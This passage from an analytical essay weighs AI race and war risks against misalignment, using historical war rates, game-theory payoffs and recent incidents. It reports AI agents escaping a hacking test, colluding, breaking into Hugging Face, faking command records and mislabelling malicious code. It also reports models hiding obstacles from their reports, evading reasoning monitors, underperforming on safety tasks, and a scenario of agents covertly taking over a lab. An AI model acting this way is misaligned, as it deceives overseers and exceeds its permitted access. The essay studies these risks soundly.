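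One objection is that multiplying a long chain of probabilities makes almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects catastrophe by default, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The fifth probability should be conditional on the first four premises, so it applies to a world where alignment has proved hard and AI has done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who pictures today's world instead will choose too low a figure, just as a modeller who ignores attackers' skill will underestimate how often they complete both steps. The chain also leaves out catastrophes that don't require all six premises.

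The opposite danger is that people tend to find a detailed story more believable than they should. Splitting it up reminds them that every part has to be true. Like the cyber model, the chain is valuable because two people whose estimates multiply to 1 and 20 per cent can find out which premise they disagree about. But unlike the ransomware figures, the six probabilities don't come from counts of past cases.

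### How often great powers fight

An estimate for state competition can start from history. Since 1816, great powers have fought on opposite sides in at least eight substantial wars. These are the Crimean War, the wars between France and Austria in 1859, Austria and Prussia in 1866, France and Prussia in 1870 and Russia and Japan in 1904, the two world wars, and the Korean War, in which Chinese and American troops fought each other. Whether Japan in 1904 and China in 1950 were great powers is debatable. Eight wars in 210 years is one every 26 years or so. If the chance were the same every year, the chance of at least one in a decade would be:

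1 − (1 − 8/210)¹⁰ ≈ 0.32

Other ways of counting give very different answers:

| Wars counted | Period | Wars | Chance of at least one in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 1816–1953 | 8 | 45% |
| All eight | 1816–2025 | 8 | 32% |
| Those that killed over a million people | 1816–2025 | 3 | 13% |
| Any since the Korean War | 1954–2025 | 0 | 12% |
| World wars only | 1816–2025 | 2 | 9% |

The figure for the years since 1953 uses Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible rate of war as equally likely before the record is taken into account. Without a rule like this, 72 years of peace between great powers would imply that war is impossible.

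Which row to use depends on whether something has changed since 1953. Nuclear weapons are an obvious candidate, because they make a war between great powers far more dangerous to start. But wars occur irregularly, so a long gap can also be luck. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated that the relative peace since the Second World War would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statistics alone could distinguish it from a chance lull.

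Forecasts of a war between the United States and China could in principle take account of what is new, but their record isn't encouraging. In January 2023 General Mike Minihan of the US Air Force wrote in a memo that his gut told him the two countries would fight in 2025, and they didn't. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed more than 350 experts for *Welcome to 2035* (2025), and about 40 per cent expected a world war within ten years. That figure is the share of experts who expected a war, not the probability they gave it. If those experts thought a war 60 per cent likely and the rest thought it 10 per cent likely, the average probability would be 30 per cent.

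A war between the two countries also needn't be about AI. About 65 per cent of the same experts expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within the decade, and that dispute is much older than the AI race. But the dispute and the race are hard to separate, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. To isolate the race's effect, a forecaster would have to estimate the chance of war both with and without the race.

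AI may also make the historical record a poor guide. None of the eight wars began because a government expected a rival's new technology to give that rival lasting control of the world. The nearest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, when the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from catching up. That is reassuring, but it is only one case. AI could weaken the deterrence that may have kept the peace, for example by helping one side find the other's missile submarines. It could also prevent a war that would have begun with a mistake, by giving governments better intelligence. We can't tell from the record which effect would be larger, and the record doesn't cover domination without a war.

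### Comparing estimates with different evidence

The cyber model, the record of wars and Carlsmith's chain all end in numbers, but the evidence behind them differs a great deal.

| Quantity | Main evidence | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware attempts in one scenario per year, without AI | Crime reports, surveys and assumptions | 75 to 20,000 |
| Chance of a great-power war in a decade | Eight wars in 210 years | 9% to 45% |
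| Chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 | Arguments and one person's judgement | 0.1% to 40% |

These ranges mean different things. The first comes from multiplying low and high estimates, the second from different ways of counting wars, and the third from different opinions about six premises. All three could be too narrow, since each was calculated by assuming its model is correct.

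The war figure is based on real events, but it loses much of that advantage when converted to the same scale as Carlsmith's. At the historical rate, the chance of a great-power war with over a million deaths between 2026 and 2070 is 47 per cent. Carlsmith's 5 per cent refers to existential catastrophe, so the comparison also requires the chance that such a war would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. If that chance is 1 in 100, war contributes about 0.5 per cent, a tenth of Carlsmith's figure, while at 1 in 10 it contributes 4.7 per cent, almost the same as his. No past war has had that result, so the probability that decides the comparison is as speculative as any in Carlsmith's chain. Also, only part of the 47 per cent would be due to AI.

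A ranking that leaves out the ranges can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose good records show that risk A has a probability between 4 and 6 per cent, with a best estimate of 5. Risk B is speculative, and an analyst thinks 0.1, 3 and 40 per cent are equally plausible. B's middle value is 3 per cent, so A looks larger. But the average of B's three values is 14.4 per cent, almost three times A's best estimate, and someone who wants to minimise expected harm should use the average. If the two disasters would be equally bad, B should rank first, even though the analyst thinks there is a two-in-three chance that A is more probable.

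That doesn't mean speculative risks should always rank first. B's high average comes almost entirely from the 40 per cent, which may be the least supported value. If a critic persuaded the analyst to replace it with 10 per cent, the average would fall to 4.4 per cent and A would rank first again. A minister who is shown the ranges can see that the order depends on that one value and ask for the argument behind it.

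## Why do some put state competition first?

People who put state competition ahead of misalignment do so for two reasons, which lead to nearly opposite policies. Some fear that their country will lose the race to build advanced AI, and want it to go faster. Jay Clayton, who thinks the risk of not being first is high, is in this group. Others fear the race itself, because it could end in a war, a pre-emptive attack or a military accident, and want the rivals to slow down or reach an agreement. A general might worry, for example, that a computer will mistake a missile test for an attack.

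Both arguments are usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most capable people at every kind of mental work.

### The fear of losing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the assumptions behind this view in order to criticise it. In outline, the argument has four premises:

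1. Advanced AI will give whoever controls it a large and lasting advantage.
2. A rival with that advantage would use it badly.
3. The rival is close behind and will not stop.
4. If one side holds back, it gives the lead away.

Many people who support racing to build AGI accept that it could escape human control. They can still worry more about losing to a rival state if they expect engineers to solve alignment in time but think losing would put their country under the rival's permanent rule.

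The idea that competition with China comes first took hold in Washington before Donald Trump returned to office. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that three claims became popular in American policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate for good. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios journalists who spoke privately to President Biden's senior staff and concluded that the staff cared more about beating China than about anything else in AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

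Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and in September 2026 he insisted that "[w]e are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). It isn't clear from the slogan what the winner wins, which could be control of the world, a stronger army or most of the market for AI. Some AI companies hold a milder view. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. However, Amodei now wants to slow the pace as far as the American lead allows.

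In reply to Trump, the Chinese government said that "confrontation and vicious competition" would make AI hard to govern, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. The statement is weak evidence of China's plans, because a government racing to develop AI would also have good reason to say this.

### How long would a lead last?

In the strongest version of the argument, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, which Nick Bostrom defines as enough of a lead to achieve complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would be enough. If AI advances through a series of levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

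ChinaTalk estimated the current gap at six to seven months. A Mozilla report cited by Mint puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, only 4.4 months behind the best closed American ones. A gap of a few months could matter more if technology advanced faster. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by the researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI may well bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. The four-year American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not give the United States control of the world, but a five-year lead in every technology might matter more. Progress could be faster still if AI systems were designing their own successors.

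The leader would also have to stop its rival from copying its work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only level five keeps out the best-resourced state hackers. A state that stole a model would still need the skill and computers to run and improve it, but could avoid much of the cost of developing it.

Even a country that kept its lead might fail to use it. Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND told a US Senate subcommittee that, in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first (*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre, 2025). Britain, for example, was the first country to use tanks in battle, in 1916, but Germany used them more effectively in 1940.

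Nuclear weapons may set a further limit. The political scientist James Fearon makes this case in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy almost all its weapons in one strike, and could never test the plan under real conditions. The defender could build decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect vital systems from any network. Fearon concludes that even a state with a far stronger economy and conventional army could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Critics reply that people trying to guess what a superintelligence could do are like gorillas trying to guess how humans might defeat them. This is a reason to be less sure of Fearon's conclusion, but not evidence that a way around nuclear deterrence exists. His argument also offers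 little reassurance to most countries, because they have no nuclear weapons.

Supporters of racing can also argue that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better ones, might turn a small lead into a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such a fast process would make people more likely to lose control of AI, and that a country that lost control would not dominate others. Still, the winner might be lucky or careful enough to keep control.

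A country could reasonably fear losing even if its rival's advantage were not decisive. A rival with better AI might win a war over Taiwan or break into other countries' power grids. But the losers could hope to catch up, so the defeat would be more like those that states have suffered before, and taking great risks to avoid it would be harder to justify.

### How bad would a world led by the rival be?

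The case for racing also depends on the winner's advantage, meaning how much better off a state is if it builds advanced AI first than if a rival does. Almost any government would feel threatened by a rival that could dominate the world. It is less obvious that everyone else should prefer an American victory, and people on online forums about AI risk have debated this at length.

One contributor, an Australian who favours the United States, thought the greatest loss in a future under the Chinese Communist Party would be moral progress. Liberal societies have come to care about groups they once ignored, whereas a permanent one-party state might never correct its mistakes. The contributor blamed institutions rather than culture, since Taiwan shares much of China's heritage and is a liberal democracy. Average welfare might still be fairly high, in the contributor's view, because a party that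 nobody could overthrow would have less reason to police what people say, and superintelligent planners could avoid blunders such as the Great Leap Forward, which led to a catastrophic famine. The contributor conceded, however, that entrenched dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control.

Others questioned whether an American-led future would be so different, since a president who controlled a superintelligence could also use it to stay in power. Defenders of the United States replied that courts, voters and a free press make this harder, and that the public would be more likely to hear about a dangerous mistake. One commenter leaned slightly towards a Chinese-led future, partly because they thought the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment was more common in the West. A researcher responded with a survey in which 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese participants consistently endorsed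 eternal punishment, compared with 10 to 14 per cent of Americans, but admitted that online surveys are unreliable on such abstract questions.

Participants also disagreed about which country would be more likely to stop a dangerous AI. A party determined to keep power might see a rogue superintelligence as a threat to its rule and act early. But officials who fear punishment may hide a problem from their superiors for too long. One participant attributed about two-fifths of the harm from a Chinese victory to a higher chance of a misaligned takeover, and the rest to a worse future if there is no takeover. If that is right, much of the harm expected from losing to China comes from misalignment risk.

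Perhaps the most useful reply was that the more realistic choice is whether China gets AGI six to twelve months after the United States or three to six months after, rather than which of the two countries gets it.

### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that the race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He sees mainly American companies competing with each other.

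Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agreed in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers let anyone download their models. In October 2026 the two philosophers and Matthew Rendall judged that China still did not appear determined to reach superintelligence first. A contributor to the forum debate drew a similar conclusion from China's refusal to buy Nvidia's H200 chips after the US lifted its ban, since a country in a great hurry would presumably have bought them.

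Mitre, by contrast, told the Senate that leading AI laboratories in the United States, China and elsewhere were "in hot pursuit of AGI". Both accounts could be true, because a company can pursue AGI even if its government has not made it a priority. But the government could later make it one and take over the company's work. The evidence therefore weakens the claim that China will not stop, but does much less to weaken the claim that it could catch up.

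Misjudging a rival's progress can be dangerous. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped to start the Manhattan Project, although Germany never came close to building one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI in the past. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released an impressive model in early 2025, commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares fell sharply. Later analysis suggested that the model's performance was in line with existing trends. A government that wrongly believes its rival is only months behind may skip safety tests unnecessarily, so it has good reason to check the rival's progress, for example by tracking how much electricity Chinese data centres use.

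Companies also have an interest in the idea of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how politicians and industry leaders use it to resist regulation. OpenAI, for instance, argued that rules on copyrighted material would harm America's chances against China. A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. The word "race" can also mislead by suggesting a finish line, as a Lowy Institute commentary observes. If AI spreads through the economy as electricity did, no country may ever definitively win.

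### Would holding back give the lead away?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use invented payoffs to represent the choice between racing and holding back. They start with payoffs that reflect how supporters of racing see the situation, then revise them in three steps. Each row gives the payoff to one government.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
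| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, each government does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't race, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival does. But if both race, they get 2 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

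The payoff when both race falls from 2 to 1 because a race makes several catastrophes more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or does comparable harm. Their list includes a takeover by misaligned AGI, preventive war, deliberate misuse by whoever controls an obedient AGI, and a gradual transfer of power to systems that each follow instructions. Solving alignment would directly prevent only the takeover.

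A race may also make alignment harder to solve. Much safety research is meant to help developers recognize when a system has become too dangerous, but that knowledge is of little use if competition keeps them from stopping. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next arrives.

Supporters of racing reply that researchers learn most about alignment from the most advanced systems, which could also do some of the research. Some people who worry about misalignment want the United States to have a larger lead, because a country that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety tests and still be in front. This only works if the leading country is willing to use its lead that way, and Trump has refused.

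Doubts about whether the winner would dominate lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Yet on these numbers, racing is never the worse choice. A government gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Any doubt that the rival will hold back would therefore make racing the better choice.

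Their conclusion therefore depends on the benefits of cooperation, which raise each government's payoff from 3 to 5 when both hold back. Each government now does best by doing whatever its rival does, a situation that game theorists call a stag hunt. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. If cooperation raised the payoff only to 3.5, the outcomes would rank in the same order, but the chance of the rival holding back would need to be more than two in three.

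If the United States races because it fears that China will, Chinese leaders may decide that they have to race as well, which would make the fear self-fulfilling. The two countries could instead agree on limits, with inspections and penalties for cheating. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence, with each side ready to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure about this proposal because a missile strike on a data centre could lead to nuclear war.

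A supporter of racing can object that the rise to 5 assumes the two sides could reach an agreement and keep it, which is the point in dispute. Inspectors may be able to find a very large data centre, but better training methods could one day let a cheat do without one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, since they think no rival is. That leaves the difficult case of a rival that will probably race.

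They set aside a possibility that would strengthen their argument. If a race could end in human extinction, both governments might be worse off racing each other than losing. The payoff when both race would then be below 0, and a government would do better to hold back even if it knew its rival was racing. So whether to race against a determined rival may depend on how likely misalignment is to end in disaster.

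### The fear of the race

People who fear the race itself don't have to believe that China wants to rule the world, or even that AGI is possible. Their concern is how frightened governments behave. Mitre's testimony lists five national security problems that AGI could cause:

| Problem | What could happen | Type of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One state suddenly gains a decisive weapon, such as a cyber attack that leaves its victim unable to reply in kind | State competition |
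| Systemic shifts | The states that make best use of AGI gain power at the expense of others | State competition |
| Empowered nonexperts | AGI teaches amateurs to make dangerous weapons | Misuse |
| Artificial entities | AGI acts on its own and resists being turned off | Misalignment and loss of control |
| Instability | The pursuit of AGI leads to misjudgement and war | State competition |

Three of the five concern state competition, but Mitre does not rank them, so the list isn't evidence that rivalry is the largest danger.

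The most direct route to war is a preventive attack on a rival that seems about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that a state would launch one. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and cyber attacks or air strikes might not end a rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

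Complacency about superintelligence lowers the risk of conflict between states but raises the risk from misaligned systems. A president who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy is unlikely to bomb a rival's data centre to prevent it, but is also unlikely to guard against misalignment.

War could also begin with a misjudgement. Nobody can count AI capability the way satellites count missile silos, so two governments might each believe they would win. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already disabled its defences. It might also fear that its rival could find its submarines and destroy its nuclear weapons before it could launch them. Fearon may be right that no AI could do this reliably, but Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe, and a false fear could be enough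 to make them strike first.

People can worry about military accidents without believing in superintelligence. As weapons become faster, officers have less time to check a warning, and governments may hand more of the decision to machines. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system already automated part of the process of launching a nuclear attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite experiments in which language models showed a worrying tendency to escalate towards nuclear war. Machines might be less likely than people to act rashly in a crisis, but an enemy could try to trick them, and they might miss something that a human would grasp.

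Sarah Kreps also worries about instability, but she thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. In her view, the greatest danger is a long period in which no government knows what its rivals can do. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the same collection that speed is the danger, because it encourages companies and states to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, and competitors in a race have a strong reason to keep secrets. Fearon considers individuals and small groups who use AGI to make weapons of mass destruction a greater threat than war between great powers.

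Evidence that a lead in AI brings little power would weaken the fear of losing the race much more than it would weaken the fear of war, because states could still go to war over power they wrongly believed a lead would bring. An official who exaggerates that power to get more money for the national programme may also give a rival a reason to attack that programme.

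## Why do some put misalignment first?

A country that won the race to superintelligence would be the first to run a system that might be able to defeat that country. People who put misalignment first think this is a greater danger than any rival state poses, and that it would remain even if every rival dropped out.

AI systems can already work for many hours without help, and developers are trying to make them work for longer with less supervision. People who put misalignment first think that a system might soon be able to copy itself to other computers, hide what it is doing and resist a shutdown, so that people could no longer correct it. Even without hating anyone, a system with almost any aim has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not pursue the aim afterwards.

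Developers also can't choose a system's aims directly. They train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, and models with different aims could earn the same scores. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare training to evolution. Evolution favoured human ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar gave them energy. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Someone who had watched only the ancestors would have had little reason to expect this.

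Some people put misalignment first because a failure to align AI could be permanent. Engineers can study a collapsed bridge and build a better one, but people who had lost control to a superintelligence might never get a second attempt. Such a failure would also affect every state. One country's defeat in a race may be another's victory, whereas an American system with harmful aims would threaten Americans as much as anyone else.

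Supporters conclude that misalignment outweighs any harm the world could recover from, including a war with tens of millions of deaths. Their argument doesn't depend on giving weight to future generations, since 8 billion people are alive now, but it does require the probability of a takeover to be more than tiny. It doesn't place misalignment above a permanent dictatorship under the winner of the race, because the world would not recover from that either.

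### From near-certainty to serious concern

Yudkowsky and Soares hold the strongest form of this view. They expect that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They want an international ban on developing it, which states would enforce by attacking data centres as a last resort. If they are right, it makes no difference whether the United States or China builds superintelligence first.

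Someone can accept much of their reasoning and still be far less certain. Joe Carlsmith's six premises cover similar ground, and his first estimate of the risk was 5 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to modern AI, told the BBC in December 2024 that he saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. He expects rival states to cooperate against a takeover because none of them wants to lose control to a machine, just as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to avoid nuclear war.

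Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has said that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own, so he evidently thinks safe designs may exist. Hinton and Bengio both signed a 2023 statement that made the risk of extinction from AI a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, without ranking it first.

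### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave a hacking test called ExploitGym to many AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without the internet, and break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two of the investigators work for METR, a research group that tests AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research.

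The agents were trying to pass the test. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the ExploitGym tasks are impossible, because the flaw they involve can't be used to break in. The agents soon discovered a shortcut to the right answers, but they expected an automated marker to check how they had found the answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the marker made no such check. Many of the agents had known the correct answer for days, and the attack did not raise their scores.

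This is good evidence that current methods do not ensure that a system will have the aims its developers intend. The agents' written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they joined in anyway to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. In about 7 per cent of the records Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had faked an entry so that it appeared to run one command while running another. OpenAI found that similar cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it.

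OpenAI was also slow to notice the problem. The first message between agents appeared on 12 May, and one team saw signs later that month, but the company's security alarm did not go off until 19 July. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack, which he called one of at least 80 such incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge, which may help its defence but also suggests that the problem is not limited to one careless company.

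The incident is much weaker evidence about a takeover. The agents escaped from their test environment, but once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they began stopping the tests and locked the main model away. The company had also reduced its usual safeguards for the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped to reconstruct the attack said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Wijk and colleagues found that when agents gave a reason for faking records, it was always to fool the marking program, not people. But the agents were not open with people either. One used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a false, harmless-sounding description. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so that remains unknown.

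Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is more pessimistic. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she compared the incident with the simple cheating researchers had seen six months earlier and judged it "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the systems that monitor them and gradually gain control of the company's research. If governments and armies depended on the company's AI by then, the agents might be able to seize power by force.

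Readers of her essay raised doubts. One listed ways machines might take over, such as new weapons or a sudden robot coup, and thought most would not be feasible in six months. Another suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to finish a task, and that communicating and concealing things happened to help.

Cotra's "50%" is a feeling about how much of the route has been covered, not a probability. The second half may also be much harder than the first. A hidden operation would need an aim that outlasted any one test, and it would have to stay hidden from people who suspected it existed and were searching for it. There were some hints in July that this is possible, when agents adopted goals from one another and some projects continued after the agents that began them had stopped. But nobody has seen agents pursue power for its own sake over months while hiding from their developers.

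### One shelved model and one "low" rating

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model also carried on with projects without asking for permission. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it was less prone to give up when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the danger of unauthorised behaviour. Persistence and unauthorised behaviour are hard to separate, because an agent that keeps looking for ways round obstacles may treat a safety rule as one of them.

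OpenAI's decision to hold the model back supports both sides. Sceptics of an AI takeover expect companies to test their models and withhold faulty ones, as OpenAI did. But OpenAI had trained this model for sale and still couldn't make it stay within its instructions.

By November the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning.

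In another result from OpenAI, researchers gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on AI capabilities. The model met about 10 per cent of the hidden requirements on the safety tasks and 16 per cent on the capabilities tasks, as Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Soares took this as a sign that developers have no idea what is going on inside their models and should back off. Marcus Williams saw no evidence of a strategy, and thought the model might treat the safety tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing openly. Even under this less sinister explanation, developers can't assume that AI will help them solve alignment.

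Anthropic is less worried about its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Three weeks later, it kept the rating at "low" in the *System Card* (2026) for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

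Some of the incidents involved Anthropic's own models. Four of these models gained access to real organisations' systems after an outside tester mistakenly left them connected to the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Anthropic found no evidence that the four had coordinated with other agents, tried to evade oversight or pursued goals beyond their tasks.

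Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) justifies the rating by arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without the company knowing. It concedes that abilities could change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Outside opinions matter because a developer has an interest in a favourable verdict on its own product. METR criticised the report's methods but agreed that the risk is low, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

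Someone can rate the risk from today's models as low and still be very worried about later ones. Yudkowsky and Soares make their prediction about superintelligence, and Claude Opus 5.5 is not superintelligent. Small risks can also add up. If "low" meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe for each new model (an illustrative figure, not Anthropic's), and the risks were independent, releasing 50 such models would carry about a 5 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

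Critics can fairly ask what evidence would count against the argument. If a model that misbehaves in a test is misaligned, and one that behaves well may only have recognised the test, no test result can be reassuring. One answer is to check whether auditors can find a hidden aim that was deliberately trained into a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have such an aim and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could not inspect the model's inner workings or its training data, failed. If auditors kept succeeding as models became more capable, that would be a good reason to worry less.

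### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the argument goes wrong much earlier, with the assumption that superintelligence could suddenly overpower the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around them. They expect hospitals, banks and armies to need time to adopt AI too, especially where mistakes have serious consequences, and this would give people time to correct problems.

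Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power. They argue that a company won't let an AI system run its factories until the system has proved reliable in smaller jobs, and that a system that would turn the world into paperclips when asked to make some would fail in those jobs first. A system might behave well until it had power and then change, but they regard deception as an engineering problem, which developers can work on with monitoring and limits on access. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

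The break-in at Hugging Face fits poorly with part of this view, because the agents took access instead of being given it after a successful trial period. But they got in through ordinary security flaws, which engineers can fix, and better security is the sort of defence that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

Those who put misalignment first can also reply that slow adoption elsewhere does not slow down the AI companies themselves. According to Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated that AI was making research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. In Cotra's scenario, the trouble starts inside such a company, years before cautious institutions such as hospitals adopt AI. METR's estimate weakens the argument from slow adoption, but it doesn't establish that a takeover is likely, because faster research doesn't by itself make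 a system uncontrollable.

### The danger from other people

Others accept that AI may become extremely powerful but think people will do the most harm with it. Rulers, terrorists and criminals already have aims that would hurt others, whereas it is only a prediction that AI will develop harmful aims of its own. An obedient system may even be worse in the wrong hands, because a well-aligned weapon would fire on a crowd when human soldiers might refuse. James Fearon, for example, fears small groups armed by AI.

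In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026), Chris Hyams, the former head of the job site Indeed, blames the people who are speeding up AI. He argues that risks can be catastrophic without "killer robots", and he is as concerned about unemployment, disinformation and the use of AI by authoritarian governments as he is about extinction.

People who put misalignment first have two replies. The first is that human attackers usually have something to lose. A dictator wants subjects to rule and can be deterred by the threat of retaliation, while a misaligned system might need neither people nor cities. The second is that nobody can use a superintelligence to conquer the world unless it obeys, so the more powerful the system, the more a would-be conqueror depends on someone having solved alignment.

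Neither reply covers weaker systems. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen doesn't need a superintelligence, and may not care about retaliation. Misuse could therefore kill millions of people before any AI system could take over. The case for putting misalignment first is stronger for permanent catastrophes, but those also include a lasting dictatorship run by people whose AI obeys them.

### Near-term and long-term risks

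People often call misalignment a "long-term" risk and war, misuse and unemployment "near-term" ones. These labels confuse when a harm would begin, how long its effects would last and how much evidence there already is for it. A world dictatorship founded in 2030 that never fell would be near-term in when it started and long-term in how long it lasted. Misalignment has already occurred, in the attack on Hugging Face, which did limited direct damage.

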